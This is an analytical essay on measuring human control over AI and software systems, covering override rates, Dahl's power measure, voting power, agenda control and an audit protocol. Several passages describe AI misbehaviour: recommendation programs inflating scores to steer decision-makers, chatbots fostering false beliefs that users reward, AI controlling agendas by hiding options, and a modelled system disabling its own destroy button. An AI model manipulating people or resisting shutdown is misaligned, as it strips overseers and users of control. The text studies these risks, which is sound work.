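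Dahl applied the measure only to relations among people, but the same subtraction works between a person and a program. Our depot manager decides each morning whether to send a second van to a district. Suppose she sends one on 90 per cent of the days when the dispatch program recommends it and on 20 per cent of the days when it doesn't. The program's power over her decision seems to be 0.7. But it mostly recommends a second van on busy days, when she might have sent one anyway. To separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of a busy day, the company could choose the recommendation at random for a few weeks. If she then sends the van on 70 per cent of the days with a recommendation and 40 per cent of the days without one, the program's power over her decision is 0.3.

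The company can use the same test to measure the manager's effect on the program, because she can mark a district as busy before the program writes its plan. Suppose the company adds or removes these marks at random, and the plan includes a second van on 35 per cent of the marked days and 30 per cent of the unmarked ones. Her effect on the program is then 0.05, one sixth of the program's effect on her.

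*M* measures influence but not whose goals the influence serves. The manager may have asked for a program that tells her when to send vans, or the supplier may earn a fee for each van and have tuned the program to recommend more vans. An investigator would still need the intervention test to tell these cases apart.

We can compare the two numbers because both concern the same decision. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it was impossible to say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that students and drivers were comparable.

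Investigators who can't randomise have to rely on records, which can mislead them. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 American senators by how the Senate's decisions varied with their votes. This method would rank a senator with no influence first if he always guessed how the majority would vote and voted the same way. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A program that predicts a manager's choices well would look powerful for the same reason.

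### What the override rate hides

A company can count how often people reject its software's advice even if it won't randomise that advice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking this override rate over time, along with how long people have to decide and how many tasks the AI handles.

Good advice and blind acceptance can both produce a low override rate. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. One officer finds the 50 wrong ones and rejects them. Another rejects 50 at random, and so catches two or three of the errors. Both have an override rate of 5 per cent. An external audit found that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the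 European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). We can't tell from this 5 per cent override rate alone which of the two officers they resembled.

People sometimes don't override a program's decision because they aren't allowed to. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A low override rate there could therefore reflect managers' restrictions as well as advisers' trust in the program.

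A high rate doesn't prove that people are in control either. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, study a program whose designer wants to steer a human decision-maker, whom they call the judge, through recommendations alone. The judge sees some features *x′* of a case and a recommendation *n* between 0 and 1, and makes a decision *g*(*n*, *x′*). The program has more information, *x*, from which it calculates the decision its designer wants, *f*(*x*). The program has full control of the judge in that case if and only if some recommendation *n* satisfies:

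*g*(*n*, *x′*) = *f*(*x*)

In other words, the wanted decision must be one that the judge would make after some recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is true.

A manager's override rate could be close to 100 per cent while his employer gets exactly the decision it wants. For example, a loan manager may be too cautious about good risks. When a program reports that an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1, he acts as if the odds were the square root of that, 2 to 1, which is a chance of 0.67. His employer wants him to act on 0.8. If the program reports 0.94 instead, or odds of about 16 to 1, he acts on odds of 4 to 1, which is the 0.8 his employer wants. This still counts as an override because he has changed the program's number, as he always does.

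Such steering can't move the manager beyond the ratings he is willing to give. If he would never rate a certain kind of applicant above 0.6, no recommendation will get him to 0.8. This limit preserves some of his control, but it may also preserve a prejudice, and Xu and Dean suggest that firms could use such programs to offset a manager's racial bias. The designer can learn how the manager responds without experimenting on him, using records from a period of honest recommendations, if applicants who looked alike to him received different scores.

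A manager who realises that the scores are inflated can discount them, and the designer can then inflate them further. If each keeps reacting to the other's last move, the scores end up carrying almost no information. If each anticipates the other, the program gives only a range that contains the right answer, and the manager chooses within it. Suspicion therefore gives him back some control but leaves him with worse information. These results assume that the program can identify the best decision perfectly and that the manager has no information the program lacks, so they show what recommendations could achieve in ideal conditions. A manager with information of his own, for example from meeting the applicant, may be harder to steer.

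### Complacency

Researchers can test whether people follow advice because it is good by making some of it wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a study of "cognitive surrender", or letting an AI's answer replace one's own reasoning. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted the chatbot followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

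Participants overrode 7.3 per cent of good advice and 20.2 per cent of bad advice. They could tell the difference a little, but an overall override rate would hide how little. Suppose people behaved the same way with a program that was wrong 50 times in 1,000. They would reject about 79 recommendations, a rate of 8 per cent, which might look like healthy supervision of a good program. But they would catch only 10 errors and miss the other 40, and in the remaining 69 rejections they would replace a right answer. People might well trust a more accurate program more, and they would then catch fewer errors.

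Some people who follow a wrong answer would have got the question wrong by themselves, so following it is not always deference. Dahl's subtraction accounts for this by comparing people who had the chatbot with people who did not. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), those with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The 15-point loss measures the harm from bad advice better than the rate at which people followed wrong answers, which was 80 per cent.

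Trusting a chatbot can also be sensible if it is usually right. To rule out this explanation, a second group of researchers used a model that was usually wrong on their questions. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people answered 27 per cent of the questions correctly without AI and 9 per cent with it. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy with AI only to 16 per cent. This is strong evidence that the advice displaced better judgement, but weaker evidence that people were careless, because participants who had found other chatbots reliable had some reason to trust this one.

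In both cases the researchers knew the right answers and the participants had little at stake. AI systems can also mislead professionals, who have more training and more to lose. The EDPS paper describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience.

The EDPS objects to the assumption that a decision isn't automated as long as a person approves it. Drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, it lists four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to override it in practice, and intentions that fit the role. Organisations can undermine the last condition. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that people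 were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An alert, well-informed reviewer can therefore still approve decisions that harm the applicant.

The EDPS calls for standard measures of oversight, and two practices it describes could supply some. At airport security, software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener notices. The depot's owner could likewise plant a few bad plans and stop any that the manager approved from reaching a courier. The second practice is to record a person's own judgement before showing her the recommendation. How often she then changes her mind, and whether the change is an improvement, is far more informative than how often she agrees with the recommendation. But recording her judgement first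 may make her more attentive, so the result may not reflect how she usually decides.

### Disempowering conversations with chatbots

People often ask chatbots for advice about their own lives, where there may be no right answer to compare with the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had other Claude models rate each conversation instead of reading it themselves.

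The study defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Since a transcript rarely reveals somebody's real values, the study mainly rates the *potential* for each of these, from none to severe. A chatbot that confirms a user's belief in a plot against him creates potential for distorted beliefs. A user who relies on it to tell him whether he is a good person creates potential for distorted value judgements. The third category, distorted action, includes cases where people asked for word-for-word romantic messages, with instructions on how many hours to wait, and apparently sent them unchanged.

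Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. The other two categories of severe cases were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which accounted for some 40 per cent of all use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone seeking relationship advice.

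Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message because "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They point out that these are probably underestimates, because people who regret taking advice may not return to tell the chatbot.

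Errors in the ratings could push the figures the other way. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a moderate case could still be rated severe. Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small error rates. If the process wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, it would produce about 750 false cases, compared with the roughly 1,140 severe cases of distorted belief it reported.

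The study has no comparison group either. Someone who lets Claude write her messages might otherwise have copied a friend's suggestions, so we can't tell how much the chatbot changed what she did. This matters less for the finding about approval. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies that train chatbots to please users may therefore be rewarding behaviour that takes control away from those users, and a satisfaction survey would not reveal it. Sharma and colleagues do not rule out that people simply like to defer.

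### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a RAND report (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), models group decisions with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one choice. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement settles a choice whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive after losing any one member.

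Three proposed metrics describe decisive coalitions: how they are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Consider a board of five people that decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but their composition changes: one is entirely human, six contain two people and one AI seat, and three contain one person and both AI seats.

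In the model, human agency can erode in three ways. People can lose their place in decisions, which Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement. AI systems can gain decision-making power, which they call AI enfranchisement. The new board has experienced both. AI systems can also gain agenda control, shaping which options reach the people who decide, even if no AI system has a vote.

In the formal end state of this process, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Whether that is alarming depends on who is in the coalition. A committee of people that must decide unanimously also has only one minimal coalition, which includes every member, so each member has a veto. If the coalition is one AI system, people have lost control of the decisions unless they can still change or remove the system.

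Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such an end state. The AI systems would have to decide to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems embedded in many institutions would be costly and complex. Gafni (2025) offers some mathematical support for the first reason. He studies groups that use their voting rule to decide whether to replace that same rule. Under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, he proves that a dictatorship is the only rule that can never be replaced this way. This supports the worry about the end state, but it is fairly encouraging about earlier stages, because a group could in principle vote out any other rule. The proof also covers only changes made through the rule itself, and not outside intervention, such as a company's owners abolishing a board that would never vote to abolish itself.

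### Voting power

The Banzhaf index is a standard measure of how much voting power each seat has, which the composition of coalitions doesn't show. For each voter, we go through every way the others could vote and count the cases in which her vote is decisive, meaning that it would change the result. Dividing her count by the sum of all voters' counts gives her share of the power.

On the board with three people and two AI seats, a seat is decisive when the other four split two against two, which happens in 6 of the 16 ways they could vote. This count is the same for all five seats, so each has 6/30, or 1/5, of the power.

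That calculation treats the two AI seats as independent. If both run the same model on the same information, they will probably vote alike, and the board in effect has four voters, the three people and an AI block with two votes. The block determines the result unless the three people are unanimous, so it is decisive in 6 of the 8 ways they could vote. A person is decisive only when the other two people both oppose the block, which happens in 2 of 8 cases. These counts (6 + 2 + 2 + 2) total 12, so the block has 1/2 of the power and each person has 1/6.

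Suppose a board decides by majority, with one vote for each of three people and two for an AI model. The model holds two-fifths of the votes but half of the power. If each person voted by tossing a coin, the board's decision would match the model's vote seven times out of eight, since the model would lose only when all three people opposed it. The company that supplies the model can change both of its votes with one update, so it may hold some of the board's authority without having a seat.

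A voter's power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. The Mathematics Democracy Institute describes three parties with 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have equal power. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* describes a county board where three of the six representatives had no power, because two of the three larger districts could always decide the result regardless of how the smaller districts voted.

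Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as military decisions. But a voter without any power can still belong to a decisive coalition, as an extra member whom the others don't need. A company could therefore comply by adding people whose votes never matter. The requirement would be harder to evade if it applied to minimal decisive coalitions, where every member is necessary.

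The Banzhaf index is calculated from the voting rule alone and ignores how people actually vote. If the three people on our board always agreed, they would win every vote and the AI bloc would have no effect. To measure the AI seats' influence on a real board, an auditor could switch both seats to a different model for a random selection of votes and see how many decisions changed.

### Agenda control

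Whoever controls the agenda can decide the result without voting. Suppose three managers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are choosing how to improve deliveries:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Electric vans | Cargo bikes | Parcel lockers |
| Ben | Cargo bikes | Parcel lockers | Electric vans |
| Chloe | Parcel lockers | Electric vans | Cargo bikes |

Ana and Chloe prefer vans to bikes. Ana and Ben prefer bikes to lockers. Ben and Chloe prefer lockers to vans. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

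A meeting program has managers vote between two of three options, then between the winner and the third. Bikes beat lockers, vans beat bikes, and lockers beat vans, so whichever option the program holds until last wins. The managers cast every vote and reject no recommendation, so they would appear to be in charge by both the override rate and the Banzhaf index. But vans win whenever the program schedules them last and lose otherwise. If the schedule counts as the program's act, Dahl's *M* is 1 − 0, its highest possible value.

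The managers could vote tactically. If vans are held back until the last round, Ben can see that a win for bikes in the first round will lead to a win for vans, his least favourite. He therefore votes for lockers in the first round, and lockers win overall. But a designer who expects tactical voting can still get any result by changing the order. To get vans, for example, the program would now hold back bikes until the last round.

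Such circles may be uncommon. If three voters each rank three options at random, a circle appears in only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in 18. When one option beats every other, the order makes no difference as long as people vote sincerely. Leaving an option out is a more general form of agenda control because it works even when everybody agrees. All three managers might have preferred to hire another courier, but they can't vote for an option they were never shown. Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know what the AI had excluded.

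William Riker's essay *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* compares Dahl's definition with one that treats the ability to restrict outcomes as the essence of power. The second definition fits well when a program lists the options people choose from. An auditor could measure this restriction by asking people to list their own options before they see the program's list, then checking which of their options are missing from it and how often a missing option would have won. People who have used the program for years may no longer think of the missing options, so the auditor should also ask some people who have never used it.

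### Counting the goals people can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure what people could achieve if they wanted to. They begin with a list of goals a person might have and estimate her capability *C* for each, which is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, with a reduction for delay. Her power, in bits, is:

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

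The sum runs over all the goals on the list. The exponent can be any number above 1, but they consider 2 a natural choice. Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more than gambles. A courier who is sure to get whichever of four schedules she asks for has log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of power. If she gets the one she asks for only half the time, she has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits, the same as a courier with a single guaranteed schedule.

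Because the list includes possible goals as well as people's current ones, the measure would register a loss that reverse adaptation hides. But it has the same problem as counting options, since shifts on ten identical apps could count as ten goals. It also requires a model of how people behave and how the world responds, which would be difficult to build for a real workplace.

Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power with a formula that gives the most weight to those who have the least. The simplest version is −log₂ Σ 2^(−*I*), summed over people, where *I* is each person's power in bits. Two couriers with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has 0, the score falls to about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. An operator therefore can't use a larger gain for one group to hide another group's loss.

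Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems. Using simplified mathematical models, they argue that a system pursuing it would offer people a manageable number of choices and sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. They say it might also have less welcome effects, such as giving people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate, or accidentally gaining more power than it gave people, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. In a model where the system could disable its own pause and destroy buttons, it would usually leave the pause button working, unless people were too likely to press it or depended too heavily on the system's help. But it would disable the destroy button in most cases, because destroying the system would permanently end that help.

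They reply that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the system would produce them only when they increased human power as the formula measures it. That assumes the formula captures everything that matters about power. People with such a system might be able to reach more goals than before and still be unable to get rid of it.

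## Combining the criteria into one test

Stix and colleagues leave open the question of how to quantify a loss of human control that stops short of extinction. There seems to be no standard test, but an investigator can build a workable one from methods that safety engineers and social scientists already use.

### A protocol

The investigator starts with one stream of decisions, such as which courier carries which parcel, and draws a boundary around everyone and everything that can affect those decisions. Safety engineers do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) applies to the algorithms of city governments. The people with a direct stake first name the losses they want to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of welfare benefits. Engineers then draw the control structure, with instructions running down the page and feedback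 running up. They look for instructions that could lead to a loss in bad conditions and work out how that might happen. For instance, a human check might fail when staff are under pressure.

At the courier company, the drawing would include the supplier that sets the software's objective. An investigator who studied only the manager and her screen would miss the supplier. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) discusses how gradual damage to a control structure can end in a loss of control, so the drawing also needs updating.

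Next, the investigator lists the parties and chooses which level of goal to assess, since control is always relative to both. A courier who can decline a single job may have no say over her weekly hours, so scoring her on single jobs and the directors on annual strategy would be misleading. If the chosen level is how the company shares out a week's work, the investigator writes down each party's goals at that level and, where records allow, its goals before the company adopted the software.

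Each criterion then needs a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For reversibility, the measure could be 1 minus the residual effect three months after withdrawal, with a score of 0 for any party that can't get the system withdrawn. For goal-setting, it could be the difference that a party's requests make in an intervention test. For alternatives, it could be the quality of the party's fallback, capped at 1.

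The evidence behind each score gets its own grade. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sorts studies into three grades: "reasonable" if readers can interpret the findings with moderate confidence, "proceed with caution" if the findings are only suggestive, and "insufficient" if the flaws are too serious for the findings to support the claim. The grade should not change the score, because if the investigator marked down every doubtful score, a lack of evidence could be mistaken for a loss of control.

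The investigator should fix the definitions and thresholds before collecting any evidence. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) points out that a researcher can now ask an AI model for many plausible rubrics for the same concept, each drawing its boundary slightly differently. An investigator who had already seen the evidence could pick the rubric that gave the verdict she wanted.

Nobody knows where the threshold should be. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues made it a research priority to find the points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until someone finds those points, any threshold is a judgement, so the investigator should report whether a slightly different threshold would change the verdict.

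Suppose the investigator sets the threshold at 0.3 and gets these results for the courier company, with the grade of the evidence in brackets:

| Party | Reversibility | Goal-setting | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 0 (reasonable) | 0.1 (reasonable) | 0.75 (caution) |
| Depot manager | 0 (reasonable) | 0.5 (reasonable) | 0.9 (insufficient) |
| Directors | 0.6 (caution) | 0.8 (caution) | 0.7 (caution) |
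| Software supplier | 0.6 (caution) | 0.7 (insufficient) | 0.9 (caution) |

The courier is below the threshold on two criteria, the manager on one, and the directors and the supplier on none. Averaging each column would hide this, because the directors' high scores would offset the courier's low ones.

The table shows how much control each party has now. To claim a loss of control, the investigator needs to compare it with a second table, from before the software was introduced or from a similar company without it, because the human dispatchers the software replaced may also have ignored what couriers wanted.

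### How the combining rule changes the verdict

Suppose a party's scores are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 under system A, with the 0.1 for alternatives, and 0.6 on all three criteria under system B. Three common rules give these results:

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the three scores multiplied together) | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |

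The average puts A slightly ahead, while the minimum puts B far ahead.

Averaging lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. This is reasonable if the criteria can substitute for one another, and to some extent they can. For example, a courier who could move to an equally good job tomorrow needs less say in how the current job works. Averaging also uses all three scores, and their random errors partly cancel out.

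However, the average can pass a system that a party has no way to leave, and its result depends heavily on the weights. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out that equal weights are still a choice of weights. If alternatives counted for three-eighths of the total instead of a third, A and B would tie, and any greater weight would put B ahead. The handbook also warns that overlapping indicators count twice. Reversibility and alternatives overlap, since having plenty of human dispatchers makes it easier for a town both to withdraw the software and to do without it.

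The minimum is the right rule if every criterion is necessary, because then no surplus can make up for a deficit. The OECD handbook makes a similar argument about countries. An analyst who believes that economic growth cannot compensate for a loss of social cohesion should not use an average or a geometric mean. (The handbook's own alternative compares countries by their rank on each indicator, which is more complicated than taking the minimum.)

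But the criteria are not strictly necessary. Governments kept control when they permanently eradicated smallpox, and most households keep control of their evenings without any alternative to mains electricity. The minimum also depends only on the lowest score, so A's two high scores could fall from 0.9 to 0.2 without changing its result. Measurement error also usually makes the minimum too low. If a system's three true scores are all 0.6, but each is equally likely to be measured as 0.5 or 0.7, at least one will come out at 0.5 seven times out of eight.

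The geometric mean is a compromise that, for a given increase in one score, rises most when that score is the lowest. If A's operator raised its score for alternatives from 0.1 to 0.2, the geometric mean would rise by 0.11. Raising one of the high scores from 0.9 to 1 would add less than 0.02. The average would rise by the same amount in both cases. The drawback of the geometric mean is that a single score of 0 makes the result 0, as it does with the minimum.

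### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the concept it is meant to measure. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, argue for separating disputes about a measure from disputes about the concept. They distinguish the background concept, which covers everything people mean by a word, from the systematised concept, which is one researcher's explicit definition. Researchers then use indicators to turn that definition into scores.

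Their example is a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000. A critic might say that the indicator fits the researcher's definition badly, or that the definition is wrong. Similarly, someone who thinks control means commanding others rejects the definition of control as setting and achieving goals, and measuring couriers' hours more accurately would not change that person's mind.

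Once people agree on a definition, they can check whether an indicator leaves out part of it or includes something outside it. Pamela Paxton found that several scholars defined democracy as including universal suffrage but measured only whether men could vote. A goal-setting score would have a similar gap if it counted the requests a company accepted but didn't check whether the software's behaviour changed.

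Researchers can also check whether the indicator agrees more closely with other measures of the same concept than with measures of a different one, as it should. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* allows this kind of comparison because it collects both drivers' reports and data on their behaviour. If drivers say they are in control but the car doesn't respond to their steering, at least one of the two measures is measuring something other than control.

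The remaining check is to assume that a well-established causal claim is true and see whether the scores fit it. Political scientists have used the claim that democracies do not fight one another. One test supported the claim with a graded measure of democracy, but not with a measure that sorted countries into democracies and non-democracies, which is evidence for the graded measure. Few claims about control are secure enough for this check. One candidate is Aghion and Tirole's result that a manager with more to supervise has less real authority over each part, but it comes from a theoretical model.

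Researchers often skip such checks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks in which more than half relied on a contested definition or none at all, and slightly fewer than half had no argument or evidence for their validity.

### A lift, an autopilot and a tax office

A test of control should also give sensible answers in cases where people already know the answer.

A passenger takes the lift to the fourth floor of an office building. The lift goes to whichever floor she chooses, so she scores close to 1 for goal-setting. She could stop using it today and climb the stairs as well as she ever could, so she scores about 1 for reversibility. The stairs are slower, so suppose she scores 0.7 for alternatives. With these scores, the lift passes the test under every rule for combining them.

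Her colleague who uses a wheelchair has the same first two scores but 0 for alternatives. The average is still 0.67, but the minimum is 0, which raises a flag. The flag is correct if the landlord may switch the lift off whenever he likes, even if he has never done so. If the law makes him keep it running, he has little power over her, though a breakdown would still strand her. A flagged case therefore needs a closer look before anyone concludes that one party controls the other.

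An airline pilot gives the autopilot a heading and an altitude, and can disconnect it and fly by hand. If she still flies well by hand, she scores well on all three criteria. A pilot who has lost that skill might fail on reversibility with an identical autopilot, so the investigator has to test the pilot as well as the autopilot. The passengers score close to 0 on all three criteria, since they can't change course or get off. They would score the same if the pilot flew by hand, so the autopilot hasn't reduced their control.

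The tax office is a harder case. A taxpayer who wants to decide how much tax she pays scores 0 on all three criteria, so every rule flags the system. That is correct, because she doesn't control her tax bill and isn't meant to under the law. Voters are a separate party with their own row. They can elect a parliament that changes the rates or abolishes the tax. Many of them may also want everyone to have to pay, which an individual right to opt out would prevent.

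Suppose the tax office now buys a program that selects people for investigation, and neither ministers nor parliament can find out or change what it looks for. The taxpayer's row stays at 0, but the voters' score for goal-setting falls. A test with a single row for "the human" would not show that drop.

These cases are a reason to screen with the minimum score rather than the average. For each party the minimum flags, the investigator should then ask whether that party accepted the low score to get something it wanted more, and whether anyone could use the low score against it. The average is more useful for tracking one system over time, as long as the three scores are reported beside it.

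### Gaming and missing evidence

New York City's law on hiring software shows how easily companies can avoid a published test. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

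The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. Many employers say their tool is exempt because it does not entirely replace human decisions, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). The investigators therefore could not tell an employer that was breaking the law from one the law did not cover. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

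A company could escape a test of control in the same way, by paying someone to approve every output. To prevent this, an outsider should draw the boundary, and the test should measure what happens when the approver objects. The company should know the definitions and thresholds in advance but not the dates of the trials. If it knew that the software would be switched off on 1 March, it could hire extra dispatchers for the day. The investigator could give the dates to a third party beforehand so that nobody could accuse her of choosing a convenient day afterwards.

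The system's owner also holds most of the logs and contracts and can decide which to release. The researchers in New York reasoned that employers would publish favourable audits and withhold those that revealed bias, for fear of lawsuits. The OECD handbook notes that no statistical test can show that data are missing because of what they would have revealed, which makes such gaps especially hard to handle.

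Suppose system A's owner withholds the evidence on alternatives, where the true score is 0.1. An investigator who filled the gap with the average of the other two scores would enter 0.9, and A would get 0.9 under every rule. Reporting the whole possible range is safer. That range is 0.60 to 0.93 for the average and 0 to 0.9 for the minimum. The owner can narrow it by releasing the evidence. This would be unfair to a small firm that never kept such records, so the investigator should also accept evidence that is easier to collect, such as a day of watching the depot work without the software.

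Workers may have their own reasons to hide evidence. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes loan officers whose main task was to enter data into an AI system and pass its decisions on to applicants. They began altering the data to influence the decisions. An investigator who relied on the bank's rules would give them almost 0 for goal-setting, which would be too low. But if she published the correct score, the bank might stop them from altering the data, so she would need to interview them in confidence and avoid identifying them.

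### Control and welfare

People may gladly give up control that takes effort to exercise, and be better off for it. If a test counted every such benefit as a gain in control, any system that made people comfortable would pass it.

In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) offers a way to distinguish the two. He argues that a person is free to choose between A and B only if her preference is decisive, so that she would get A if she preferred A and B if she preferred B. It isn't enough that she happens to get what she wants, or that someone with power over her lets her have it.

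A person's preference can be decisive without any effort on her part. Pettit borrows Amartya Sen's example of an unconscious patient whose doctors withhold a treatment because she would have refused it, although they think withholding it makes her recovery less likely. Her preference determines what happens, even though she decides nothing at the time and may be worse off medically.

The investigator should therefore measure welfare separately, by what people gain and how satisfied they are. Gains and satisfaction can move in opposite directions. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An "advisor" proposed trades, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposals, and a "delegate" traded for the player. Although 44 per cent of participants liked the advisor best and only 19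 per cent the delegate, a group's total gains rose significantly only when its members had access to the delegate. With the advisor and the coach, players often changed or ignored good suggestions. The game was stylised, and players could choose on every turn whether to use the AI, so delegating meant giving up control of only one trade at a time.

People also value making decisions for its own sake. In Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, participants could keep a decision or delegate it, and the experimenters found the point at which each person was indifferent between the two. Each option amounted to a gamble for money. When the same people later valued those gambles with no mention of who had made the decision, they valued the ones from delegating 16.7 per cent more on average. They had accepted worse gambles in order to decide for themselves. A measure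 of welfare based only on money would miss this benefit, and a satisfaction survey would not separate it from other sources of satisfaction.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to whether control has fallen, because people can object to a loss of control only if they notice it. Sharma and colleagues studied rated conversations with Claude. Those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Those in which users appeared to have acted against their own values got a much lower share, probably because many of those users had already expressed regret.

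Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill or act of deference as disempowerment. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with GPS. Leaving out such cases is reasonable as long as the GPS works, and the reversibility score covers what happens if it stops.

If our depot manager is happy to let the program plan her mornings, the investigator can ask her to take the job back for a week. If she can do it, she has only delegated the work, even if she finds it tedious and her plans are worse than the program's.

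## Recommender systems

Social media users follow accounts that publish far more than they can read, so software has to order the posts. Most large platforms rank posts by predicted engagement. For each post, the software estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including a reply, a retweet and a stay of at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Suppose a reply counts for 10 points and a long stay for 5. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a reply and a 10 per cent chance of a long stay scores 10 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.10, or 0.9. Another post, with chances of 1 and 12 per cent, scores 0.7 and appears lower. Neither score takes into account whether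 the user would be glad to have read the post.

The user wants posts that she would choose if she thought about it. The app's owner wants people to spend time in it, because that is when they see advertisements. Regulators, at least in the European Union, want users to have a real choice about how software selects the posts they see. A feed can serve any one of these goals well and the others badly.

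### Switching the ranking off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could leave the ranked feed with one tap. A second tab showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leaving the ranked feed also undoes its effects on users. The study recruited active American users, 4,965 of whom completed it. At the start, 76 per cent of them used the ranked feed, which is the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They therefore ran two experiments, one on switching the ranking on and one on switching it off.

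The effects below are in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. A rise of 0.12 would move someone in the middle of the group past roughly 5 per cent of the others.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
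| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

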